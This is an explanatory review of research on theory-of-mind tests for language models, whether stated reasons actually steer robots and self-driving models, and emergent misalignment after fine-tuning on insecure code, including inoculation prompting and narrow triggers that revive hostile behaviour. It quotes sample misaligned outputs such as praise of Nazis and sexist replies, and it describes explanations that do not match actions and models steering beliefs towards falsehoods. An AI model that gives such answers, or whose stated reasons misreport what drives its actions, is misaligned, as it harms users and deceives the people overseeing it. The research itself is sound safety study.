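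Newer models don't reliably do better on SimpleToM either. In *Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6-Luna scored 49.7% on a subset of 891 SimpleToM questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash 67.0%, and the much older Llama-3.1-8B 65.3%. On another collection in the same study, GPT-5.6-Luna scored 81.5% and Llama 65.1%. A model's score on one theory-of-mind test is therefore a poor guide to how it will do on another.

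### Tests that require action

Some researchers object that tests of this kind measure the wrong thing. In *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to answer questions about someone's mental state, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to that person. They had models play simple games with very simple partners and found that a model could be good at either one and poor at the other. They argue that people usually want the functional kind from a machine that works with others.

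Even the literal tests may also measure something else. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) describes a system in which a language model translates a story into a formal list of events and an ordinary program works out what follows from them. Scores rose substantially with this system. If a program can solve a test by tracking who was in which room, the test may mostly measure how carefully a system keeps track of events.

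*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of theory of mind on the same tasks. Teams of agents, usually two or three, share a simulated house. Each agent has private information, can enter only some of the rooms and can send only a few messages. For example, one agent might know which cabinet an object belongs in, while only its partner can reach that cabinet. The team succeeds if everything ends up in the right place. Afterwards, each agent answers questions about what the others know. The paper kept only tasks that the agents could complete when they all had full information, so failures should come from mishandling who knows what rather than from trouble moving around the house.

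On the harder half of the tasks, seven models answered an average of 45.0% of the belief questions correctly but completed only 3% to 8% of the tasks on single attempts. No model succeeded at the same task in all three attempts. Gemini-Pro answered 63.3% of the belief questions correctly and completed 6.7% of the tasks. Juneja and colleagues examined 40 failures and traced 37 to poor coordination over who knew what. In one, an agent told its partners which cabinet to use only after they had put the object on the wrong one.

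The generator for the harder tasks was given mostly tasks that leading models had failed, so low scores partly reflect this selection. On the other half, where the selection was a little milder, Gemini-Flash completed 42.5% of the tasks on single attempts but answered only 27.5% of the belief questions correctly. Gemini-Pro also did better on the tasks than on the questions. Evidently, completing a task doesn't always require being able to answer questions about what a partner knows.

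In Rocca and colleagues' game, two copies of a model each play a character with a profession and must choose the same word from a list of four without communicating. Suppose one is a chef, the other a gardener, and the words are "knife", "spade", "herbs" and "time". If each knows the other's profession, "herbs" is the natural choice because it suits both. If only the chef knows the other's profession, and both are aware of this, the chef should choose "spade", since the gardener has no reason to think of knives. If neither knows, Rocca and colleagues expect both to choose "time", which is unrelated to either profession.

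Gemini 3.1 Pro coordinated as expected almost every time in the first two versions. In the third, it did poorly unless the prompt told it to reflect on the other player's identity and knowledge. Most of the 13 other models, all smaller, made the expected choice in only about 20% to 30% of games in the second version, often because the better-informed player failed to account for its partner knowing less. The third version is a less certain test, because a chef who sees "spade" on the list might reasonably guess that the partner is a gardener.

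*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could change what characters believe as well as answer questions about those beliefs. One goal, for example, was to make Liam believe that Ava is in the break room when she isn't. The models could control what each character saw by moving people and objects between rooms. GPT-5 achieved about 80% of its goals and was the only one of six models to beat the human participants, although its performance varied more from setting to setting. On goals that involved false beliefs, there was no clear difference between GPT-5's success at acting and its success at answering questions about the same situations, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success were about an eighth as high when it had to act.

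On the SimpleToM test, GPT-5 had scored 98.5% on awareness but only 64.4% on behaviour. The instructions may explain the difference between the tests. A goal worded as "make Liam believe" already indicates that beliefs matter, much as the reminder did in Mary's case. In SimpleToM and in the shared house, the model has to infer this without such a cue.

### Knowing what someone wants

Even a perfect score on all these tests wouldn't show that a model would help the people it understands. Unlike an assistance game, the tests don't reward a model for advancing anyone else's goals. Slater and colleagues chose which beliefs the models should produce, and the models tried to produce both true and false ones, though they were less successful with the false ones. The same inferences can help a model explain something clearly or persuade someone of a falsehood. For example, an assistant trying to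 warn Mary about the can and a shopkeeper trying to sell it to her both need to understand that she can't see inside it.

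## Training robots and cars on stated reasons as well as actions

A language model can answer correctly that Mary doesn't know about the mould and still predict that she will report it. A robot's or car's stated reasons can similarly be disconnected from what it does next. A driving model might write that it is slowing for a pedestrian and then slow down, but the cause could be the pedestrian, what it has just written, or a misleading cue such as the brake light.

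Rationale-supervised training, which adds explanations to the demonstrations, could improve a system's conduct in two ways. Learning to produce explanations may train the network to detect features of the scene that it would otherwise miss. The explanation may also steer the action at run time. Either effect could improve driving, but only the second makes the explanation faithful to how the system chose its action.

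### Thoughts translated from a solver

Hu and Clune tested Thought Cloning in BabyAI, a simulated grid of nine rooms containing coloured balls, boxes, keys and doors. Each task is a written mission, such as opening a door and then picking up a ball. The agent sees only the 7 × 7 cells in front of it and can't see through walls or closed doors, so it often has to search several rooms. The longest missions take more than 500 steps.

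The agent has two parts. A thought generator reads the mission, the observations so far and the agent's earlier thoughts, and writes the next thought. An action generator reads the mission, the observations and the current thought, and chooses a move. Training minimises the following penalty, summed over the steps t of each demonstration:

−α log P(thoughtₜ | mission, observations, earlier thoughts) − log P(actionₜ | mission, observations, thoughtₜ)

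Hu and Clune set α to 2, which gives thoughts twice the weight of actions. If the agent gives the recorded thought a probability of 0.5 and the recorded action a probability of 0.8, the penalty for that step is 2 × 0.69 + 0.22, or about 1.6. Behavioural cloning would include only the 0.22 penalty for the action.

The demonstrations came from BabyAI's hand-coded solver rather than from people. The solver keeps a stack of subgoals and works through them. Hu and Clune used fixed rules to turn its internal states into sentences such as "open red door to explore". They generated a million demonstrations this way, occasionally inserting a random thought and a few random actions to imitate the noise in real recordings.

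The thoughts in this experiment therefore stated the true causes of the actions. The solver opened the red door because its current subgoal was to explore behind it, and the thought reported that subgoal. Hu and Clune hope to train future agents on videos of people talking as they play, but they accept that such agents could learn false but persuasive rationalisations.

The experiment compared Thought Cloning with a behavioural clone that had nearly the same design as the action generator and trained on the actions alone. Because this clone was smaller than Thought Cloning, the experiment also included a control of equal size. The control had a thought generator but no penalty for departing from the recorded thoughts, so the generator could pass on whatever numbers helped predict the actions. Over five training runs, Thought Cloning solved more unseen missions than either model when tested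 after each quarter of training (p ≤ 0.021). Its advantage over the clone therefore didn't come from size alone.

Thought Cloning's advantage over behavioural cloning grew as missions moved further from the training data. Hu and Clune measured this distance by the number of steps the solver needed and by a complexity score, which adds up the tasks in a mission and any constraints on their order. Training missions averaged 84 steps and a score of 2.7. The hardest test missions needed more than 425 steps or scored 9, and had less than a 0.02% chance of appearing in a training sample. Thought Cloning had a significantly higher success rate at every level of difficulty. When both methods trained on the harder missions, it still did better at every level except a complexity score of 4, where both were close to perfect.

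Hu and Clune also replaced the agent's thoughts with the solver's. Given these correct thoughts, the same action generator performed almost perfectly even on the hardest missions. This is good evidence that the actions depended on the thoughts, and that most of the remaining failures began with a bad thought. Because the actions depended on the thoughts, a monitor could also halt the agent as soon as it wrote down a forbidden plan. The monitor prevented almost all violations in three tests, which banned touching red items, picking up balls, and picking up the mission's target object.

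In tests, an early version of the agent went back and forth between wrong plans, a failure that resembles compounding error. Its action generator had received the solver's correct thoughts throughout training, so the agent had never practised recovering from mistaken ones. Switching abruptly to the agent's own thoughts during training produced nonsense, but switching gradually worked.

### A robot arm that reasons before each move

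In *R³*, Wu, Qu and colleagues (2026) used a vision-language model to steer a simulated robot arm that pushes eight blocks around a table. A typical task is to form a V-shape with three named blocks. Before each move, the model writes its reasoning and then a short instruction, such as to move the red block left. A separate, fixed policy carries out the instruction without seeing the reasoning.

Another AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, stood in for the human expert. Wu and colleagues first fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, on Gemini's reasoning and instructions for six tasks. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on nine tasks, without showing it Gemini's reasoning. Qwen wrote its own reasoning, and a third model rewarded it when its instruction matched Gemini's in meaning. For comparison, they trained another copy of Qwen to imitate only Gemini's instructions.

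On five arrangements that neither copy had practised, the copy that reasoned did better each time, by 3.9 to 14.2 percentage points. On the nine practised tasks, its results ranged from 10.3 points worse to 28.3 points better. However, only the reasoning copy was trained with reinforcement learning, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning.

Wu and colleagues' results from before the reinforcement learning give a cleaner comparison, because both copies of the model had the same trajectories and the same kind of training. On the six tasks in the fine-tuning data, the copy trained with Gemini's reasoning averaged 43% and the copy trained without it averaged 42%. On the five held-out tasks, the averages were 35% with reasoning and 29% without, so reasons helped only on unfamiliar tasks. Most of this gap came from arranging blocks in a diagonal line, where the copy trained with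 reasoning scored 37.8% and the other scored 18.2%. Over half of the gap on that task existed before fine-tuning, since the original model scored 34.6% when it reasoned first and 23.8% when it didn't.

Gemini wrote the reasoning in these demonstrations while choosing each instruction. In another version of the training data, it explained its moves afterwards. On the eight tasks outside that data, success averaged about 30% with the original reasoning and 28% with the later explanations. Later explanations may therefore be almost as useful for training. But Gemini was explaining its own moves, and Wu and colleagues suspect that explaining a person's moves would be harder.

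### How Alpamayo-R1 learned to explain its driving

Recordings of human drivers don't include their thoughts, so someone has to add the explanations later. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a model from the chipmaker NVIDIA that writes a short account of what the car is doing and why, then plans its path for the next six seconds.

Some explanations in existing collections of driving data gave vague advice to be cautious, or mentioned sunny weather that had no bearing on the driving. Others cited events that happened only after the driver acted, because the labellers had watched the whole video. A model trained on those explanations would learn to cite causes that hadn't yet appeared in its input.

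NVIDIA's labelling starts from a moment about half a second before the driver reacts to something. Human annotators watch the preceding two seconds and mark anything that could influence the driver, such as a red light or a stopped truck. They watch the next six seconds only after marking these possible causes, then choose the driver's decision from a fixed list and write an explanation linking it to causes they marked. GPT-5 produced most of the labels by a similar procedure, and roughly a tenth of the labels are human-verified. The collection covers 700,000 video segments.

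This procedure guards against hindsight, but it can't recover what the driver was thinking. A driver who slows near a crossing may have noticed a pedestrian or may have been looking for a side street. Unlike the solver's thoughts in BabyAI, the explanation is a plausible guess at the cause.

At run time, the language model processes the camera images and the car's recent motion, then writes its explanation. A second network, the action decoder, reads the language model's internal record of the images, the motion and the explanation. It begins with a random sequence a₀ of accelerations and steering curvatures, and refines it in small steps:

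aₜ₊δ = aₜ + δ · v(aₜ, o, reason)

Here t measures progress through the refinement, not time on the road. The default step size δ is 0.1, which gives ten steps. The decoder computes the correction v from the current sequence aₜ, the observations o (images and motion) and the explanation, so the explanation can influence the path. But v also depends directly on o, and the equation allows the decoder to learn a v that is the same for every explanation.

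NVIDIA compared this model with versions trained on trajectories alone and on trajectories with brief labels for manoeuvres, such as "gentle decelerate". Each model proposed six paths, and its error was the average distance between the human driver's path and the closest of the six.

| Training data | Error in ordinary driving | Error on hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectories only | 0.834 m | 0.994 m |
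| Trajectories and manoeuvre labels | 0.821 m | 0.928 m |
| Trajectories and explanations | 0.794 m | 0.868 m |

Explanations reduced the error on hard cases by about 12%, compared with 5% in ordinary driving. The manoeuvre labels, which describe what the car does but not why, led to about half as much improvement on hard cases as explanations did, so some of the benefit of explanations may come from naming the action.

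NVIDIA also had the models drive in a simulator, in 75 difficult 20-second scenarios. The car left the road in 11% of scenarios, down from 17%. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4% to 3%, a difference of about one scenario that could easily be chance. The average distance between incidents rose from 0.38 to 0.50 km, but when NVIDIA excluded close encounters that weren't the car's fault, it rose only from 0.86 to 0.87 km.

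### Rewriting the explanation

If the explanation steers the car, changing only the explanation should change the path. Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CausalDriveBench* on a scene in which a car accelerates straight through a green light. They replaced the model's explanation with five contradictory ones in turn: a pedestrian is approaching the crossing, the light has turned red and the car must brake at once, the car should accelerate through, it should turn left, and it should turn right.

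The researchers tested two driving models, OpenREAD and Alpamayo-1.5, a successor to Alpamayo-R1. They also hid the camera images, the record of the car's motion, or both. The table shows whether the five explanations led to different paths.

| Information besides the explanation | OpenREAD | Alpamayo-1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Images and motion | No effect | No effect |
| Images only | No effect | No effect |
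| Motion only | Some effect | No effect |
| Neither | Clear effect | No effect |

Deleting the explanation but keeping the images and motion data left Alpamayo-1.5's path essentially unchanged and changed OpenREAD's somewhat. Two general-purpose models also produced nearly the same path for all five explanations when they had the images, and meaningless paths without the images.

Chembu and colleagues compared the paths by eye in only one scene. Their test shows that a driving model can ignore its explanation, but not how often this happens. It may also be sensible to ignore a sentence about a red light when the cameras show a green one. Ignoring the instructions to turn is harder to justify, because a green light at an open junction doesn't rule out turning.

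A larger test in the same study used 1,000 altered scenes. The prompt described a change, such as a pedestrian stepping onto the crossing, and asked for a new path. The Orion model gave essentially the same path as before in 98.7% of cases, SimLingo in 80.4% and Alpamayo-1.5 in 34.0%. Alpamayo-1.5's path changed meaningfully in the right direction in only 16.8% of cases. This is less direct evidence about explanations, because the researchers changed the prompt and not the model's own reasoning. The images also still showed the original scene.

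Manalu, Wazir and colleagues ran a more controlled test at the Korean university KAIST, described in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026). They studied AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo-1.5 and a version of Alpamayo-R1 that had only supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In each scene, they edited the model's written explanation and then had the model plan a path from the edited text.

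| Edit | Example |
|---|---|
| Rewrite the decision | Nudging left past a stopped truck becomes nudging right |
| Negate the decision | Stopping for a pedestrian becomes driving on because the road is clear |
| Swap in a decision from another scene | Slowing for speed bumps becomes accelerating to keep up with the car ahead |
| Replace the text with filler | Meaningless characters of the same length |
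| Delete the text | Nothing |

A model might react to any change of wording, even one that preserves the meaning. Manalu and colleagues therefore also paraphrased each explanation, and calculated the effect of an edit T in a scene s as

Δ_T(s) = d_T(s) − d_paraphrase(s)

where d is the distance between the new path and the path planned from the original explanation. Suppose that negating a decision moves the path by 0.5 m and paraphrasing it moves the path by 0.4 m. The change in meaning then accounts for only 0.1 m. To put this in proportion, they also measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras. If that distance were 5 m, the effect of meaning would be 2% of it.

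Those numbers are only an illustration, but the actual effects of changing the meaning were also small compared with those of blanking the cameras. This held on both benchmarks and across models with different designs.

Manalu and colleagues also used image-editing software to remove an object that the explanation gave as a reason, such as a stopped truck, along with its shadow and reflections. The model then wrote a new explanation and planned a new path. This can expose a model that stops mentioning the truck but still swerves around the place where it was. The test covered 157 objects for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA. From both experiments, the researchers concluded that the models' explanations were only weakly connected to their driving.

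However, blanking the cameras is a drastic change, and a much smaller effect can still matter on the road. A difference of half a metre can decide whether a car clips a parked lorry. The KAIST results are evidence of a weak link between explanation and path, which is compatible with the explanation having some influence.

### Better driving from explanations the car doesn't follow

Training on explanations could improve a car's driving even if the finished explanation doesn't affect its path. To write that the car is slowing for a pedestrian, a model needs to represent the pedestrian internally. Alpamayo-R1's action decoder has access to that representation, so learning to explain could make the pedestrian easier for the decoder to detect.

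Some robotics research supports training on stated reasons as well as actions. According to Wu and colleagues, William Chen and colleagues (2025) found that most of the benefit of robot reasoning came from using it in training, and that writing it out at run time added little more. The training benefit isn't guaranteed, though. Manalu and colleagues describe earlier work in which Song and colleagues trained driving models with and without reasoning and found that planning could remain strong without it. Song and colleagues proposed that the reasoning was a by-product.

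Wu and colleagues' own robot used its reasoning. They cut the fully trained model's reasoning short at run time. They also fine-tuned an instruction-only model on Gemini's reasoning before fine-tuning it on instructions alone. The table gives average success rates.

| Model | Nine practised tasks | Five held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 45.2% | 31.6% |
| Reasoning first, then instructions only | 47.2% | 34.0% |
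| R³ with its reasoning removed | 30.2% | 35.6% |
| R³ with reasoning cut off at 50 tokens | 35.3% | 35.2% |
| R³ with reasoning cut off at 100 tokens | 46.4% | 39.1% |
| R³ with full reasoning | 49.7% | 39.9% |

On the held-out tasks, R³ beat the instruction-only model by 8.3 points with its reasoning and by 4.0 points without it. About half of its advantage came from training, including the reinforcement learning, and about half from reasoning at run time. On the practised tasks, removing the reasoning lowered its score by 19.5 points. R³ had learned to reason before every instruction and had been penalised for very short responses, so part of that drop may have come from its unfamiliarity with working without reasoning. The figures may therefore overstate how much the reasoning itself contributes.

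The robot may rely on its reasoning more than the cars do because its tasks require it to keep track of things a single image doesn't show. To build a V-shape, it has to remember which blocks it has placed and what went wrong on the last push. A driving model can often see directly that the light is red. Wu and colleagues also point out that much of the reasoning in earlier robot systems listed the positions of objects, which the images already contained.

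The driving results leave other possibilities open. NVIDIA measured the 12% improvement on a model with half a billion parameters, while Chembu and colleagues intervened on a ten-billion-parameter version, so nobody has shown both findings in the same model. An explanation might also matter only in rare, ambiguous scenes, where it could decide which of two reasonable paths the car takes, and an average over many scenes would hide this effect.

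A decisive experiment would train several versions of one driving model on the same recordings. One version would learn actions alone, one would explain before acting, and one would act before explaining. The third version's explanation comes too late to influence its action, so any improvement over actions alone must come from having trained on explanations. A fourth version would learn from explanations shuffled between scenes, to test whether the reasons must be accurate or extra text is enough. The researchers would then apply the KAIST edits to the version that explains first, using the hard cases where NVIDIA found the largest gains.

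If explanations help only during training, the model that acts first should drive as well as the one that explains first, and editing the explanation should have little effect on the driving. If explanations also guide the driving, the model that explains first should do better, and its path should follow the edited explanation.

### Making the explanation count

NVIDIA had already noticed that its model's explanations might not match its planned actions. After supervised fine-tuning, the model might write that the car would stop at a stop sign and then accelerate, but plan a path in which the car stopped and never moved off. A program measured this by translating each planned path into basic manoeuvres and comparing them with the explanation. They matched 62% of the time.

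When NVIDIA rewarded explanations only for the grades another model gave them, the average grade rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but the share of explanations that matched the path fell to 53%. When NVIDIA also rewarded matches, the share rose to 85% and the average grade stayed at 4.5. The average distance from the human driver's path fell from 2.12 to 1.92 m.

Rewarding this match makes the explanations describe the car's next move more accurately, but it doesn't show that they influence that move. A model can earn the reward if the images determine both its path and its explanation, without either affecting the other. Chembu and colleagues list this reward among those used to train Alpamayo-1.5, the model whose path didn't respond to any of their five explanations.

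Chembu and colleagues suspect that the reward also discourages correct reasoning about unusual situations, because it favours explanations that match ordinary driving. Alpamayo-1.5 correctly answered 36.9% of their questions about cause and effect in driving scenes, while guessing would score 45.8% and the general-purpose model they treat as its parent scored 70.6%. OpenREAD, whose training graded its answers separately from its paths, scored only 2.3 points below its own parent. They base this hypothesis on three models, and they didn't retrain any of them with a different reward.

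Another approach is to design the system so that its actions depend on written instructions. The policy that moves Wu and colleagues' robot arm receives the scene and a written instruction, but not the overall goal, so it needs the instruction to know what to do. The reasoning that precedes the instruction could still have no effect on it, so they had to test this by cutting the reasoning short.

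Developers could also make the KAIST edits during training and reward the model when its path changes to fit the new reason. But a car that followed any explanation it was given would be easy to misdirect. A false statement that the road is clear could be enough to make it drive on, so the training would also have to teach the model to check its reasons against the camera images.

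## The same insecure code with different stated reasons

Changing the reasons in a language model's training data has had much larger effects than rewriting a car's explanation did in the driving studies, where the car's path hardly moved. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant's code contained security flaws that nobody had asked for and the assistant didn't mention. The resulting model gave hostile answers to questions unrelated to code. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment, meaning broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples.

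They also trained two kinds of control model. One learned from secure code written for the same requests. The other learned from the same insecure code, but each request asked for insecure code and gave a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class on security. Neither control turned hostile. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) later re-ran the experiments with all three datasets and found that the second control was not as harmless as it had seemed.

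The size of the original effect depends on the questions asked. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, gives the original rates of misaligned answers as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48 fixed in advance. Most later studies use the eight, which include questions about the model's one wish and its views on gender roles. The rates on these eight are useful for comparing models but probably overstate how often the models would misbehave in ordinary use.

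The classroom result is surprising because supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is pure imitation, and both datasets contained the same code to imitate, with only the requests differing. The two models behaved differently even on questions that mentioned neither code nor classrooms. A difference limited to classroom requests would be less surprising, since a clone might well behave differently in a different situation.

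Of the three meanings of "modelling the reasons", this is closest to training on stated rationales, except that the model only reads the rationale and doesn't learn to write it. The rationale also comes from the user. It explains why someone would want flawed code, which gives the assistant an innocent reason to supply it.

### Fitting a character to the examples

Betley and colleagues suggested that the classroom data did no harm because the assistant's conduct could be explained without malice. More generally, a language model may learn to write like the kind of character who would have produced its training examples.

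Suppose a model can play a helpful assistant or a malicious one and starts with a 1% probability of playing the malicious one. The malicious character hides a flaw in half of its code, while the helpful one leaves a flaw by accident 0.5% of the time. By Bayes' rule, one flawed reply to an ordinary request raises the probability of the malicious character to about 50%, and a second raises it to 99%. If a teacher asks for flawed code, both characters supply it equally often, so the probability stays at 1% no matter how many examples follow. A malicious character would also give malicious answers about gender roles, which would explain why the effect is so broad.

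These numbers are illustrative, and fine-tuning doesn't apply Bayes' rule explicitly. But if the account is right, simply training a model to copy conduct can produce something like inference of a hidden motive, even if nobody designed the system to do it.

The account implies that training on identical code should change a model differently depending on the request. Giordani (2025) tested this in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* by calculating how each example would change part of the open-weight model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. The changes were similar for examples with the same kind of request, and unrelated or opposite for examples with different kinds. But Giordani subtracted an average from the results before comparing them, which removes what the examples have in common and can make two largely similar changes look opposed.

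Nadaf's measurements suggest that the signals have a lot in common. He took the first training step on each dataset in Qwen2.5-14B and measured how far it shifted the model towards misaligned answers on unrelated prompts. The step on unrequested insecure code shifted it further in 69% of 75 groups of prompts, but the difference was only about 7% of the effect that the two datasets shared.

Nadaf also looked for an existing character in the model before any harmful training. He had the model process identical replies after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless or as cautious, and recorded the difference in its internal activity. The differences for four unrelated subjects, one of them code, overlapped far more than expected by chance. Suppressing the shared pattern throughout harmful fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to the original model raised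 them as high as 45.4%. The result from adding the pattern is more convincing, because suppressing it also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour in its training data.

### Other explanations

Giordani instead interprets the result as training on insecure code wearing away earlier safety training. A chat model starts as a base model that has only learned to predict text, and developers then train it to avoid harmful replies. When a model was offered a wish, one possible reply was to kill humans who were dangerous to it. The base model and the model trained on insecure code both gave this reply a fairly high probability, while the safety-trained model gave it a much lower one. On this view, the insecure code brings back old behaviour rather than creating a new character. The purpose implied by the request still matters, because it determines whether the code works against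 the earlier training.

A third explanation is the similarity between test prompts and training prompts. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) measured how close each test prompt was to the training prompts in the original model's internal representation, and found that the fine-tuned model tended to give more harmful answers to closer prompts. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. In a separate comparison of four models, it was −0.75 after training on insecure code but only −0.08 when the researchers instead instructed the models to be evil. They calculated these correlations from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, so distance predicts any single answer less well.

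Li and colleagues also rewrote advice as code without changing its content, and found that training on the code caused much less misalignment. Changes of format lowered the rate of misalignment by 52.5% on average. An account based only on the motive behind the examples wouldn't predict this, since the motive stayed the same. The results are evidence against a complete switch to an evil character, but the model could still be adopting such a character more readily in some contexts than in others.

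Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, attribute the misalignment to training for too long. They tested open-weight models at intervals during fine-tuning and found that, on average, models had acquired 93% of the insecure-coding skill before they became misaligned on unrelated prompts. OpenAI's service doesn't provide these intermediate versions of GPT-4o, so Schreiber and Goldstein cut its learning rate to 3% of the default instead. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the coding performance. These findings concern when the bad behaviour appears, but they don't explain why a classroom request prevents it, because the paper compared insecure code only with secure code.

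### Replications in open-weight models

The basic effect of insecure code has been hard to reproduce outside OpenAI's models. Schreiber and Goldstein confirmed it in GPT-4o, then trained 12 open-weight models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They gave each model 240 unfinished sentences, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote that the speaker would end the friendship when it had been trained on secure code, and that the speaker would go after the person with a gun when it had been trained on insecure code.

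Only two of the 12 models, DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) and Qwen3-235B, showed the effect in both training runs. Three others showed it in one run. Larger models were generally more affected (r = 0.67), but this correlation depends heavily on the few models above 200 billion parameters. Other bad examples did affect the smaller models, since training on reckless medical advice made all 12 models worse on the same test. That result is less surprising because the test includes questions about harm and safety.

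Nadaf's re-run challenges the classroom contrast more directly. He trained Qwen2.5-14B on both code datasets and collected 400 answers from each resulting model. The models trained on unrequested insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and the classroom models did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, so the stated reason, if anything, made misalignment worse. The rates are low, and a different AI model judged the answers, so this doesn't overturn the result for GPT-4o. But the difference Nadaf found in the first training step didn't appear in the trained models' answers.

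### Inoculation prompting

If a reason in the request can limit the damage, developers could add one on purpose. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) add a line requesting the unwanted behaviour to the start of every training example, fine-tune as usual, and leave the line out when the model is in use.

In a simple test, Tan and colleagues trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B on maths answers written in Spanish and entirely in capitals, aiming to teach one habit without the other. They trained one copy with the line "You always respond in Spanish" and another with a line about capitals. They then asked each copy to be a concise, helpful assistant, without mentioning either habit. The first copy answered in capitalised English 75% of the time, and the second answered in ordinary Spanish 96% of the time. A copy trained without either line answered in capitalised English 2%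 of the time and in ordinary Spanish 0% of the time.

Tan and colleagues then tried the method on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1:

- the original insecure code
- examples of reward hacking, where the assistant exploits flaws in how someone will score its work
- odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos.

The line "You are a malicious, evil assistant" almost eliminated misaligned answers in all three cases, and the models kept the narrow habit they were trained on. Schreiber and Goldstein report that misaligned answers fell from roughly 20% to 3% in the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. The method also worked on Qwen2.5-32B, where the original effect was weaker.

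The line has to account for the behaviour. A line about the assistant's code often containing subtle errors worked, while a similar line only about users often asking for code did not. Small changes in wording also mattered, as "You are evil" was much less effective than "You are malicious".

Tan and colleagues suggest that the added line works by making the bad examples less surprising. Training raises the score of an example's next word by an amount proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that word. If a word of flawed code has a probability of 0.01 after an ordinary request and 0.9 after the added line, then 1 − p falls from 0.99 to 0.1, and training puts less pressure on the model to change how it behaves everywhere.

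An experiment by Tan and colleagues supports this explanation particularly well. They taught Qwen2.5-7B that a character called Alice speaks German and one called Bob speaks Spanish, then trained it on German answers that followed the line "You are Alice". The model still answered in Spanish as Bob. Without the first lesson, it answered in German as Bob too. The line kept the German from spreading to Bob only when the model had already learned something that made German answers likely.

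On this account, the classroom requests were an accidental inoculation. Tan and colleagues found that classroom-trained models wrote insecure code about as often as models trained on unrequested insecure code. Some misalignment also returned when they told the classroom-trained models that the user was teaching a cybersecurity class.

### What happens when the reason returns

Dubiński and colleagues measured this return more fully. They wrapped the eight questions in text about preparing materials for a class, with a note that the answer would contain no intentional errors. Classroom-trained GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to almost none of the plain questions and to 7.1% of the wrapped ones. When asked about gender roles, it replied that women belong in the kitchen. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with or without the wrapper, so the wrapper alone wasn't responsible.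 GPT-4o was barely affected, at 0.3%.

Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment. The trigger is narrow, but it set off the behaviour even though the wrapped questions had nothing to do with security flaws. They found the same pattern after other treatments, including diluting poisoned recipes with harmless ones.

The source of the code also matters. Another AI model, Claude, wrote the original insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write its own flawed code for the same tasks, then trained new copies of GPT-4.1 on it. Training a model on its own outputs like this is called on-policy training. They compared these copies with ones trained on Claude's code. The table shows how often the copies gave misaligned answers to questions with the classroom wrapper.

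| Reason given in training | Trained on Claude's code | Trained on GPT-4.1's own code |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1% | 44.5% |
| A legitimate purpose, such as teaching | 8.0% | 0% |

Without the wrapper, the copies trained with no stated reason gave misaligned answers 57.7% and 28.7% of the time, compared with 0.2% for the classroom copy trained on Claude's code. The stated reason greatly reduced misaligned answers, even where some remained. A second way of generating GPT-4.1's code gave nearly the same result, with 0.05% misaligned answers in the classroom case. Because the two models wrote different code, milder flaws in GPT-4.1's version could account for some of the improvement.

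On-policy training was less reliable in another experiment, where models learned to give obviously false answers to trivia questions, with an inoculation line that asked for them. With the line back, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to the usual eight questions 21.6% of the time if it had trained on another model's false answers, and 11.6% if it had trained on its own. With a different line, training on its own answers lowered the rate for DeepSeek-V3.1 from 18.4% to 2.1%, but the rate for Qwen3-32B hardly changed, from 16.1% to 15.1%.

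Dubiński and colleagues also tested whether training on written reasoning helps. This is rationale-supervised training in the full sense, since the model learns to produce the reasons. Qwen3-32B reasoned before each false answer, typically noting that the user wanted a wrong one. DeepSeek-V3.1 then trained on these answers with or without the reasoning. With the inoculation line restored, DeepSeek gave misaligned answers 3.1% of the time if it had trained on the reasoning and 6.3% if it hadn't. Both rates are well below the earlier 18.4%, which came from training on answers Qwen gave without reasoning first. Most of the improvement therefore didn't require DeepSeek to see the reasons, and may have come from differences in the answers or their format.

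### Which prompts bring the behaviour back

An inoculation line can create a new trigger. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a dataset that includes personal details matching Adolf Hitler's, which appear only in answers to questions with an unusual formatting instruction. When they asked the model its name with that instruction, it said it was Hitler 31% of the time. Adding the line "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to this model's prompt reduced the rate to zero. But in models trained with the line, using it again raised the rate to nearly 100%. Telling these models never to adopt unexpected characters also led them to say they were Hitler in a substantial share of answers. The results varied widely between training runs, and a differently worded inoculation line produced a much narrower trigger.

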